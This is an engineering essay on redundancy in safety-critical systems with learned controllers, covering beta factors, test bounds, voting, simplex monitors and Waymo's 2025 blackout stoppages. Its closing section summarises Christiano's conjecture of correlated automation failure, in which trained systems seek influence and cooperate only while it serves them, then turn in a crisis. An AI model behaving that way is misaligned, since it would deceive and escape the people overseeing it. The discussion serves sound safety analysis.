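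TR 5469 describes training several models independently so that they are "unlikely to produce erroneous results for the same test cases". This is too optimistic, because Knight and Leveson's separately written programs often failed on the same test cases, and so did the digit classifiers.

The report also suggests that developers can use simulation to demonstrate the absence of common-cause failures between redundant networks. A simulation can reveal such a failure, but finding none only puts an upper bound on how often they occur in the simulated conditions. The golf cart's camera and lidar shared a blind spot that never appeared in its developers' simulator.

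### A beta factor without a record

Nuclear engineers estimate beta from decades of records of pump and valve failures, or score a design with a checklist. Learned controllers have no comparable record, and the standard checklist covers only hardware.

A checklist for networks would probably award points for different architectures, which could mislead. Among the digit classifiers, the convolutional network C1 would have a beta factor of 0.60 with a network of a different type and 0.57 with a close relative, so the difference in design did not reduce the share of joint errors. Using a beta factor from hand-written programs would be worse, because the 0.01 to 0.02 suggested by the large software experiments is roughly 30 to 60 times too low for these networks.

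This difficulty predates machine learning. Ashmore and colleagues quote IEC 61508 as stating that no algorithm for combining software measures would be correct for every application. Airbus avoided the problem on the A320, whose flight control system runs four different programs on two types of computer. It developed each program to the most stringent standard of the time and treated the differences between them as an extra precaution, without using them to justify less work on any program or claiming a number for their effect.

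That solution is difficult to copy. It works if each program is good enough alone, which Airbus could argue from the quality of its development process. Nobody has an equally accepted process for showing that a neural network is good enough for flight control. Developers who add a second network because they cannot vouch for the first need a figure for how much the difference between the two reduces the risk of failure, and they do not have one. TR 5469 mentions many metrics of diversity but leaves open whether they are suitable for choosing which networks to combine.

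### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose that the drone's learned controller completes 10,000 test demands without a failure. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For n failure-free demands, it solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or approximately p = 3/n.

For 10,000 demands, the bound is 0.03%. If severe weather makes up 1% of the demands, however, the controller has faced it only 100 times, and the bound for severe weather is about 3%. For rarer stress states it is looser still:

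| How common the condition is | Tests among 10,000 | 95% bound on failure in that condition |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1 demand in 100 | 100 | 3% |
| 1 demand in 1,000 | 10 | 26% |
| 1 demand in 10,000 | 1 | 95% |

The overall bound and the bound for severe weather are consistent. If 1% of demands occur in severe weather, a controller that fails on 3% of those demands and never fails in fair weather has an average failure rate of 0.03%.

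If both channels of a redundant pair have such a record, squaring the overall bound gives 0.09 joint failures per million demands. Squaring the bounds within each kind of weather and then averaging gives about 8.8 per million, almost 100 times as many. The higher figure still assumes that the two channels fail independently within each kind of weather.

Running a larger share of the tests in rare conditions helps. TR 5469 recommends making the frequency of rare, high-impact events in the data proportional to their risk rather than their actual probability. If half of the same 10,000 tests took place in severe weather, the bound would be 0.06% in both kinds of weather, and the figure for the pair would fall from 8.8 to about 0.4 per million.

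The same arithmetic applies to hardware, but hardware usually behaves predictably between test conditions. A battery that delivers enough power at −20 °C and at 0 °C will very probably do so at −10 °C, so a few tests in a cold chamber cover the whole range. A network's behaviour between two test conditions is not predictable in this way. Software testers often rely on the structure of a program instead and run every branch at least once. The branches of written software roughly follow the structure of the problem, but TR 5469 notes that most trained models lack this correspondence, which makes many established test methods inefficient or useless.

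The bound is valid only if the tests resemble real use and are independent of each other. Ten thousand camera frames from one foggy morning are not independent, so together they are closer to one test than to 10,000.

Conventional software has also failed after a long clean record. The A330's flight control software had supported 8.7 million flights when all three computers failed on landing at Taipei. By the same formula, that record would have justified a bound of about one triple failure in 2.9 million landings. Demonstrating a rate of one in a billion would take three billion landings without a triple failure. Bloomfield and colleagues put the fatality rate of human drivers at two to three per billion miles. To show with 95% confidence that it matches that rate, a self-driving car would need to drive 1 to 1.5 billion miles without a death, and more if a death occurred. If 1% of those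 miles were in severe weather, the bound for severe weather would again be 100 times looser.

### Two correct commands and a collision

A drone is flying towards a mast 30 metres ahead. One learned controller commands a turn of 10 degrees to the left, and another commands 10 degrees to the right. Either turn would clear the mast by about 5 metres, but if the system averages the two commands, the drone flies straight into the mast.

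Comparing the controllers' commands does not reliably detect faults either. A comparator that allows a difference of 5 degrees reports a fault when two working controllers differ by more than that. If engineers widen the limit to 20 degrees to prevent this, the comparator will also accept a controller that flies straight ahead while its partner turns.

A third controller can make matters worse. If it fails and commands no turn while the other two command −10 and +10 degrees, a voter that takes the middle value picks 0, the only wrong command. With ordinary 2-out-of-3 voting, two channels must fail before the system does, but here one failure is enough whenever the other two controllers command turns in opposite directions.

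If each controller fails once in 1,000 demands by flying straight on, and two working controllers choose opposite sides half the time, the trio fails with probability

3 × 0.001 × 0.999² × 0.5 + 3 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0015.

This is 1.5 times the failure probability of a single controller and about 500 times what the standard formula predicts. None of the increase comes from shared causes, since the controllers in this example fail independently.

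The disagreement comes more from the task than from the learning, since two separately written route planners could also disagree about the mast. Conventional flight control mostly avoids the problem because every channel computes the same control law, so correct outputs are nearly equal. The 777 also takes the middle value, and according to Ashmore and colleagues, its channels exchange information to keep their results from drifting apart. False disagreements can still occur, as they did on the A330 at Taipei. Separately trained controllers are more prone to them because nothing in their training makes them choose the same side.

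Averaging can hide errors even when only one answer is right. Doran and Reif combined the digit networks C1 and C2 in two ways. When they required the networks to agree, the pair gave 9,933 right answers and 21 wrong ones, and the networks disagreed on the other 46 images. When they added the networks' scores and took the highest total, the pair gave 9,963 right answers and 37 wrong ones. Adding the scores cannot change an answer on which both networks agree, so it must have settled the 46 disagreements, 30 correctly and 16 wrongly. Accuracy rose, but the system no longer flagged those 16 images, where a fallback could have caught the error.

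Engineers can have the controllers vote on something that has only one right value, such as the position of the mast, and let a single planner choose the side. The planner is then a shared part, so its failure belongs in the fault tree as an event on its own. They can also have the controllers vote on left or right first, keep to that choice until the drone is past the mast, and average only the commands for the chosen side. A third option is to check whether each command would cause a collision, instead of comparing it with the others. TR 5469 describes a simple version of this check, in which conventional software limits the controller's outputs to a safe range. If the range is too narrow, the limiter determines the output and the controller has no real effect.

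Another option is to use one network to select which of several others steers. Bloomfield and colleagues tried this with a radio-controlled model car. One network classified whether the car was on a straight or in a corner, and the system then took its steering angle from a network trained for that part of the track. In offline tests this worked significantly better than a single network. However, the first network sometimes selected the wrong specialist, and no other part of the system corrected this, so the three networks provided no redundancy against that error.

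When two channels disagree, a majority vote cannot settle which is right. The golf cart measured distance with a lidar and a stereo camera, and its developers decided in advance to trust the lidar and use the camera as a check. How well this works depends on how often the lidar is wrong when the camera is right, and estimating that again requires data on how their failures overlap.

### After an update

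A redundancy analysis describes the component that engineers examined, but developers often retrain learned controllers, for example after adding foggy images to the training data. Retraining can change the controller's response to any input.

Bloomfield and colleagues measured the effect of retraining on a network that classifies computer communications as harmless or as attacks. They trained it on 40% of about a million recorded sessions, then retrained it with another 40% added. On 170,603 test sessions, its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it now misclassified 784 sessions that it had classified correctly before. Based on these rounded figures, errors fell from about 3,900 to about 1,700, and nearly half of the errors after retraining were new.

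This is a clear improvement for a single channel, but it may not be for a redundant pair. Suppose a partner channel fails on 100 of the test items, and the network used to be right on all of them. If only ten of the network's 784 new errors fall on those items, joint failures rise from none to ten, even though the network now makes fewer than half as many errors as before. Bloomfield and colleagues raise this possibility for a camera network that had compensated for a lidar's weakness. They did not test it, but they found nothing to rule it out, and they also observed new errors of this kind in groups of networks.

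They call these errors regression faults, after the faults that programmers introduce while fixing others. Updates to hand-written software can also disable redundant channels. At NATS, which runs air traffic control in the United Kingdom, recent changes exposed an old fault in a flight-data server. When the main server shut down, the backup, which ran identical software, did too. Ashmore and colleagues report that the outage affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers.

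With hand-written software, engineers can often work out which functions a change could affect and concentrate their tests there. TR 5469 explains that this fails for trained models because adding examples to reduce one risk may alter the model's behaviour towards other risks, and developers cannot test the effect of those examples separately. They have to repeat the whole test programme, including the measurement of joint failures in each stress state.

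Repeating a test on a new version of the software is informative only if the test gives consistent results on the same version. On the golf-cart project, the simulator could process only about 57 seconds of driving per minute, and its timing varied from run to run, so a changed result might have come from the simulator rather than the new software.

One precaution is to update one channel and leave its partner on the old version for a while. Ashmore and colleagues suggest such pairs as a way to add diversity to conventional software with little extra work, provided that the update improved performance and did not correct a safety problem. A pair of old and new networks would need its own test, because the two versions share most of their training data. A controller that keeps learning during flight would continue to change after each test. Delseny and colleagues considered only networks that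 finish learning before they enter service.

### What still works

Much of redundancy analysis does not depend on the software's internals. A neural network runs on chips that need power and cooling, and two flight computers that share a battery will both lose power if it fails. TR 5469 states that machine learning does not change the architectural principles of safe systems, although it makes reliability and failure behaviour harder to define and guarantee.

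An early A320 incident shows how much those principles can achieve. An air conditioning failure exposed the aircraft's computers to heat. Its two elevator and aileron computers came from a batch with a part that did not fully meet the required temperature range, and both failed. The spoiler and elevator computers, which used a different type of processor and came from another supplier, took over. Had all the computers come from the faulty batch, the heat might have disabled them all. A learned controller running on two different kinds of computer would have the same protection, whatever its networks had in common.

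Environmental testing is still as useful as before for cameras, batteries and processors. According to TR 5469, many of the software measures in IEC 61508 also apply to AI, such as codes that detect corrupted data and a guaranteed maximum time for each control cycle. Coding standards apply to the program that runs the network but hardly to the network itself. Sensors that work on different physical principles remain one of the best defences against weather because they make it less likely that every network receives a bad input at once.

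Engineers can also keep the practice of claiming no more than the evidence supports, provided that they make the claim for each stress state separately. Suppose that the drone pairs a conventional channel with a learned one, and that either can fly it alone. The conventional channel fails on 20% of demands in severe weather and on 0.1% otherwise, or 2,990 times per million demands overall. The learned channel has the clean record of 10,000 tests described above. What the engineer can claim for the pair depends on what the tests covered:

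| Evidence about the learned channel | Joint failures claimed per million demands |
|---|---|
| Tests in fair weather only, so the engineer assumes that it always fails in severe weather | 2,000 |
| 100 of the tests in severe weather, but no evidence of independence | 300 |
| The same tests, plus evidence that the channels fail independently within each kind of weather | 59 |

The middle figure is the bound on the learned channel alone, because two channels cannot fail together more often than either one fails. The claim in the top row assumes the channels fail independently in fair weather, but joint failures in fair weather contribute less than one per million to the claimed figure.

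Without tests in severe weather, the second channel reduces the claimed failure rate by only a third, whereas a hundred failure-free tests in those conditions reduce it by a factor of ten. The method does not require a beta factor or knowledge of how the network works, but engineers must know how common each stress state is and recognise it when testing. They must also rebuild the claim from scratch after retraining.

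### Standards in 2026

In 2021, Delseny and colleagues listed seven challenges in certifying machine learning. Four are directly relevant to redundancy: assigning probabilities to failures, writing a specification, obtaining representative data, and keeping the system safe when a component fails. They considered only supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and excluded reinforcement learning, which many experimental flight controllers use.

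ISO/IEC TR 5469 followed in 2024 and offers three architectures. In one, a conventional backup takes over when a detector finds a problem. In another, a supervising function limits the output. In the third, several networks vote. A note in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition says that any one of these is sufficient, but the evidence does not support that for voting networks. When two networks that classify digits had to agree, about half of the better network's errors still got through.

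TR 5469 is a technical report, so it imposes no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to contain some. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes a first part with requirements for architectures, among other things, for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026. BSI, the British standards body, says that existing standards do not cover safety-critical AI comprehensively and that this makes it hard for industry to adopt the technology.

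Carmakers have had their own document since December 2024, when ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. It applies to safety-related systems with AI in mass-produced vehicles other than mopeds. It drew on TR 5469, and its draft had a clause on architectural and development measures. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard requires.

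ISO is already replacing the specification, which it marked for revision in February 2026. ISO (2026) listed proposals for a first part on definitions and a second on general requirements. In March, ISO dropped the plan to issue the second part as another publicly available specification, and it has since registered both parts as new projects under the name ISO 8800. According to the ISO entry for the second part, its requirements will not depend on the type of AI, and later parts will add detail for particular methods such as machine learning. Detailed rules for redundant networks may therefore not appear until those later parts.

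In aviation, EASA issued the second edition of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous ones, such as self-flying drones, for later. In November 2025, EASA opened a formal proposal on trustworthy AI for comment. The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published a joint paper on AI in September 2024, in which they advise developers to begin with established safety engineering principles. The paper creates no new requirements.

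## Monitors, fallback modes and remote operators under the same stress

In the first architecture in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a monitor checks the learned controller or its inputs and triggers a conventional fallback when it detects a problem. The fallback may be a simpler program, an emergency stop or a remote operator. This design does not require voting or an estimate of how similar two networks are, but it protects the system only if the monitor and the fallback still work in the conditions that made the controller fail.

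### A simple controller in reserve

The best-known version is the simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. In a dissertation that Sha supervised, Crenshaw (2008) explains it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. A complex controller normally runs the system, with a simple controller, which engineers can analyse mathematically, as a backup. The Boeing 777's flight control software similarly pairs a sophisticated primary controller with an older one derived from the 747.

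The monitor between the two controllers only has to check whether the simple controller could still rescue the aircraft after a command takes effect. It doesn't have to judge whether the command is correct, which may be impossible for a neural network's output. The states from which a rescue is possible form the recovery region, and the monitor switches to the simple controller before the aircraft leaves it.

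The delivery drone from the earlier example is flying at 15 m/s towards a mast. Its simple controller can only brake, at 5 m/s², and needs 22.5 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, the drone covers 1.5 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch to the simple controller once the mast is within 24 metres. Farther away, it can accept any command that keeps the speed at or below 15 m/s. This includes a turn in either direction, so the monitor avoids the false disagreements that make voting between learned controllers difficult.

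### When two probabilities may be multiplied

A simple backup also makes the risk easier to calculate. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two channels underestimates the chance that both fail if they are weak in the same conditions. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a different product that engineers can use instead.

In their basic case, either channel can bring the system to a safe state. Channel A is an ordinary complex program that presumably contains faults, so its developers claim only a certain failure probability. Channel B is so simple, and its developers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may contain no fault at all and never fail. Nobody can be certain of this, so the assessor assigns a probability that B is imperfect. The chance that both channels fail on the same demand is then at most

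P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

If B is perfect, the system cannot fail. If B is imperfect, at worst it fails on every demand on which A fails. Weather can make A and B fail on the same day, but it cannot put a fault into B's design. A failure of A is therefore no evidence about whether B is perfect, given the values of the two probabilities, so the two can be multiplied.

Suppose A fails on 0.299% of demands, like the drone's channels in the two-weather example, and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect. The pair then fails at most 30 times per million demands, however much A's failure rate varies with the weather. If B were instead known to fail on 1% of demands, those demands could include all the ones on which A fails, and the pair could fail 2,990 times per million, as often as A alone.

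This suits learned controllers because the difficult claim applies only to the simple channel. A neural network can serve as channel A if tests support a failure rate for it in the conditions of use, but it could hardly serve as channel B, because nobody knows how to show that a large network is free of faults.

The two probabilities are uncertain, and their uncertainties may be linked. If both teams misunderstood the same requirement, A is worse than its developers believe and B is more likely to be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby add a third number, C, for the probability of such a shared mistake, and assume that the system always fails when one occurs. The bound becomes roughly C plus the product of the other two probabilities. With C at one in 10,000, the drone's figure rises from 30 to 130 per million, of which the shared mistake contributes 100.

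Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*, derived bounds that need only a separate judgement about each channel but are more pessimistic. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, replaced perfection with "quasi-perfection", which means channel B can have a very small probability of failure.

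A reactor protection system fits the model well because shutdown is a safe state and either channel can order it. A drone above a forest has no equally safe state. In a simplex design, the simple controller acts only when the monitor triggers it, so the claim of possible perfection must also cover the monitor. The monitor can also switch unnecessarily, much as false alarms disabled three flight computers on landing at Taipei. Littlewood and Rushby extended their analysis to such unnecessary actions and to monitored designs proposed for aircraft.

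### Ice on the monitor, ice on the brakes

A mathematical proof of a controller's logic assumes that the measurements are right and the aircraft responds as expected. Freezing fog can make both assumptions false. It can hide the mast until the drone is 20 metres away, and ice on the propellers can reduce braking from 5 to 4 m/s². The table shows what happens if the monitor still uses its 24-metre rule.

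| Conditions | Distance at the switch | Braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 24 m | 5 m/s² | Stops 1.5 m short of the mast |
| Fog hides the mast | 20 m | 5 m/s² | Hits it at 5.0 m/s |
| Ice weakens the braking | 24 m | 4 m/s² | Hits it at 5.7 m/s |
| Both | 20 m | 4 m/s² | Hits it at 8.1 m/s |

The software works perfectly in all four rows. Limiting the speed to 12 m/s would prevent the collision even in the last row, but the drone must reliably detect that it is in freezing fog before the mast appears.

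The stall protection on the A320 that crashed near Perpignan was a monitor of this kind. It relied on the frozen vanes, so it never triggered. A monitor should have at least one sensor that the stress affects differently from the controller's sensors.

Physical damage is a known weakness of the original simplex design, because it changes how the vehicle moves and so invalidates a recovery region calculated for an undamaged vehicle. An extension called RSimplex adds a monitor that estimates how far the vehicle's behaviour has departed from the model, and a backup controller designed to tolerate such departures. RSimplex covers only the range of damage its designers allowed for.

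Littlewood and Rushby's bound needs a similar extension. Suppose that ice disables the simple channel's hardware on 10% of demands in severe weather, independently of the learned channel within that weather. That adds

0.01 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 200 joint failures per million demands

to the 30 that the bound allowed for design faults. If the simple channel instead reads the same blocked probe that made the learned one fail, every failure in severe weather becomes a joint failure, and the addition is 2,000 per million. At that point, further proofs about the backup's software would hardly change the total.

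### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor is meant to detect inputs unlike any in the training data. It may measure how far the network's internal features are from those of the training images, how much the outputs of several networks differ, or how badly a second network reconstructs the image. Each method produces a score, and the monitor triggers the fallback when the score passes a threshold.

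The monitor's alarm threshold is hard to choose when unfamiliar conditions are rare. Suppose fog occurs on 1% of demands, and the monitor raises an alarm on 95% of demands in fog and 1% of demands in clear air. In 10,000 demands, it raises 95 correct alarms and 99 false ones. If every alarm triggers an emergency landing, about half the landings are unnecessary, and landing on rough ground has its own dangers.

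A network may also handle an unfamiliar image correctly and misread an ordinary one, so developers need to know what share of the controller's failures, rather than of unfamiliar inputs, the monitor misses in each stress state. The monitor has its own difficulty function, which may rise in the same fog as the controller's. In the two-weather example, the drone's controller fails 2,990 times per million demands. If the monitor missed 5% of failures in both kinds of weather, about 150 would go undetected. If it missed 5% in fair weather but half in severe weather, about 1,050 would.

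The gate that shut out bad camera images on Wang and colleagues' four-legged robot is a recent example of such a monitor. Its results are encouraging for one damaged camera on a robot that can feel the ground, but they do not extend to a flying drone or to cases where the remaining sensors are also degraded.

A monitor that keeps updating its baseline can start to treat a fault as normal, as PX4's slower airspeed check partly did. Developers may also have to set thresholds again after retraining, since Doran and Reif's confidence margin did not carry over between versions of their digit network. Forecasting a problem works better than waiting for its effects, as in Roy and colleagues' overheating simulation. But this is true only if the stress builds up as predictably as heat does, and ice on a pitot tube gives a few seconds' warning.

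### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Waymo's robotaxis drive themselves, but the software can send a question to a remote human assistant when it has low confidence in what to do. The cars are designed to treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first sends an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer.

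On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Smart Cities Dive reported that the outage affected about 130,000 customers. The times below come from the utility, from Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, and from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

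| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 PM | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 1:09 PM | PG&E registers a significant outage |
| 2:20 PM | Firefighters reach the substation, where a Waymo car is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 PM | The outage peaks. Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 PM | Confirmation requests rise far above the usual number |
| 5:14 PM | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way |
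| 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 PM | The city receives the largest number of reports about the cars |

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully. But the surge of requests created a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion by waiting at intersections until an assistant answered.

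Waymo's representative at first refused to give the number of stopped cars, telling the commission in January that it was a trade secret, Axios reported. Three weeks later, the filing listed 1,593 stoppages in the affected area between noon and 11 PM. The commission defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes that leaves the car unable to proceed without outside help. Some of the stoppages had causes other than dark signals, such as ordinary congestion.

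The 829 Waymo cars that drove in the area during those hours stopped over 1,500 times, or about twice each on average. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, mistook these stoppages for separate vehicles when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled.

SFCTA's figure of "at least 63" manual retrievals should also be corrected, to at most 63. Waymo reported that the car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of the 1,593 stoppages, which is at least 1,530. Staff or emergency workers retrieved the rest. Some of those cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

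The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city also recorded effects on two fire responses, one of them at the burning substation. Its dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, including 53 minutes on a single call. A stopped robotaxi delayed one city bus or tram by 41 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents with autonomous vehicles between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. It considers 42 an undercount because its staff had more urgent work to do than file reports.

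Waymo says its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals in the first hours. The city's records are only partly consistent with this, since a car was in the firefighters' way at 2:20 PM and calls to the hotline began at about 3 PM. The records do not show whether those early cars were waiting for an answer or had stopped for another reason.

The blackout was a common cause in the strict sense. It knocked out traffic signals, which led the cars to request help, and it cut power at Waymo's facilities. The resulting traffic slowed both the cars and the crews sent to retrieve them. Calls to the fire department rose by 58% that day, so blocked streets mattered more than usual.

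### How requests outrun operators

An invented fleet shows how fast such a backlog can grow. Suppose that 1,000 cars each request help once an hour and that each request takes an operator one minute. The work amounts to 1,000 operator-minutes an hour, which occupies

1,000 / 60 ≈ 17 operators

on average. A company that employs 30 at a time has a comfortable reserve. If the requests are independent, random variation will keep all 30 busy only about 0.2% of the time.

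Now a blackout makes every car request help every ten minutes. The cars send 100 requests a minute, the operators answer 30, and the backlog grows by 70 a minute at first. After ten minutes, about 400 cars are waiting. The growth then slows, because a waiting car sends no further requests. It stops when 300 cars are driving, since they send the 30 requests a minute that the operators can handle. The other 700 stand still, and each new request waits about 22 minutes for an answer.

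The company had enough remote operators in reserve to handle independent requests, but far too few for a shared cause that made many cars request help at once. The backlog can grow even when every car is working as designed.

Even after power returned and the cars went back to one request an hour, the 30 operators would need about 35 minutes to clear the backlog. A similar lag may be one reason reports in San Francisco peaked after Waymo had suspended its service, though the cars also had to get through jammed streets to leave.

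Waymo's real numbers are not public in enough detail to repeat the calculation. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If all 70 had been on duty, each handling one request a minute and helping only the 829 cars in the blackout area, they could have kept up with one request from each car about every 12 minutes. They presumably had to serve Waymo's other cities as well.

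In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which this model leaves out. Answering requests in the order they arrived might therefore have released cars that still had nowhere to go. Poor management of the queue can then cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. Smith also wrote that the outage might have cut the wireless link, or that the cars might have rejected the assistants' suggestions. Waymo's account, published later, mentions neither possibility.

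### An operational failure?

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, said the cars' software did not appear to have failed. According to Fortune, he called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have problems.

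The 7,000 crossings support him. But the rule that a car should request confirmation and wait is part of the driving system, and Waymo has since changed it. The company introduced the rule as a precaution in its early deployment, when a smaller fleet sent fewer requests. With hundreds of cars in one blackout, the same rule became dangerous without any software fault. The failure came from combining a cautious program with a limited staff, and a test of either one alone would probably have missed it.

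Stopping is also a weaker fallback than it seems. A self-driving car that cannot continue should reach a state engineers call a minimal risk condition. Smith has argued for years that the definition should require a minimum level of safety, because a car stopped in an active traffic lane is not safe in any useful sense. The risk also depends on how many cars stop at the same time. One stopped car inconveniences the drivers behind it, but hundreds during an emergency can delay an ambulance.

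Waymo's filing describes two technical changes. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, and the company can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. In the invented fleet of 1,000 cars, cutting requests from one per car every 10 minutes to one every 40 would reduce the load to 25 a minute, which 30 operators could manage. Withdrawing 700 cars would have a similar effect if the alert came before the streets jammed.

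KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Sam Cooper of Waymo conceded at the hearing that the company had not performed well. Cooper said Waymo now keeps a communication line open for large events. It has also given its hotline staff more training and begun to sort problems by urgency. But it declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many operators it has per car, or when it would add capacity. Without those figures, outsiders cannot judge how large a surge the service could now handle.

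The hotline had already been slow on 8 June 2025, when the city had activated its emergency centre. Dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response, and Waymo acted after the mayor sent a text message. This weakens the company's description of the blackout as a novel challenge, at least for communication.

The city has asked regulators to make robotaxi companies write emergency plans and rehearse them with local agencies, and to increase the requirements as fleets grow. In an interview reported by the Cyprus Mail, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations. A second team would help with a surge in requests, but neither team could reach the cars if an earthquake cut the wireless network.

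### Lost connections, empty batteries and flooded streets

Three months later, a lost connection may have stopped a fleet in Wuhan, China. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the internet company Baidu stopped, some in the middle lanes of an elevated ring road. Police reported no injuries and blamed a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026).

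ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the stop more specifically to a break in communication with Baidu's cloud platform, after which the cars followed their minimal-risk rule and halted where they were. One passenger also recalled a customer service agent mentioning a network fault. Neither is an official finding, and FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) notes that Baidu had still not published the cause when service resumed in parts of the city in August. If this explanation is right, the cars depended on a shared network, and when they lost it, each car's fallback left it blocking the road. A Chinese national standard, whose final draft was complete in June, would require cars to handle unstable communication or failed remote assistance with their onboard systems.

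The next jam in San Francisco exhausted a different resource, some cars' battery charge. On 4 July 2026, crowds leaving a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge met unplanned road closures, and dozens of Waymo cars stalled in the gridlock. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that several ran out of charge and had to wait for tow trucks. More than 30 were stuck in the show's only parking area and blocked it for hours, according to KQED. A stationary electric car still uses charge to run its computers and sensors, and in a jam it cannot drive to a charger. *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (ALT 98.7, 2026) also attributes the dead batteries to the heavy traffic.

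Waymo's changes after the blackout concerned dark signals and communication, and would have done little to help a car with an empty battery. In fault-tree terms, the company had removed one branch under "many cars stop at once" and left others in place. A rule that sends cars away while they still have enough charge for a long delay would address the battery branch, but would mean fewer rides on a busy evening.

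In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after a robotaxi drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. It updated the software, but another car entered a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). San Francisco later had its wettest 18 November since 1918. Waymo had tracked the storm for hours and reduced its fleet in advance, and it suspended service shortly after 11 AM. The mayor still counted at least five cars immobilised on flooded streets. Operators needed half an hour to move one of them remotely, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026).

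Five is far fewer than the blackout's total, but the two numbers measure different things, and a flood covers fewer intersections than a power cut. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that Waymo withdrew its Bay Area cars at 4 AM on 23 November, before the next storm. Removing the fleet in time is the most reliable of these defences because it does not depend on sensors, operators or batteries during the storm. However, it requires a forecast, and there is none for a substation fire or an earthquake.

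### A conjecture about larger failures

In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines a much larger event of this type, which he calls a correlated automation failure. He supposes that society hands more and more of its essential work to automated systems, until it could no longer recover if many of them failed together. A local shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might then cause a few systems to behave badly. This makes the disturbance worse and takes other systems further from their training conditions, so that they fail too.

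Christiano's scenario is a conjecture, based partly on his expectation that training may produce systems that seek influence for themselves. Such systems would cooperate as long as it served their interests, and would stop when a crisis changed what they stood to gain. Waymo's cars in San Francisco, by contrast, stopped because their rules required them to wait for an answer, and nothing in the public record suggests any other motive.

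The blackout is a small example of the mechanical part of the scenario. One shock reached hundreds of machines running the same software, their responses worsened the traffic, and the traffic made the machines harder to remove. The blackout also shows that engineers can correlate the cars' responses without noticing, by adding a precaution that is sensible for each car on its own.

The event is weak evidence about whether a failure could become irrecoverable. Firefighters could push a car aside, human drivers could steer around it, and Waymo resumed service the next day in most of the city. Recovery was quick because most of the traffic, and all of the emergency response, still depended on people who did not need the robotaxis to do their work. Christiano's scenario begins after that independence has been lost, and the traffic jam does not show how likely that loss is.
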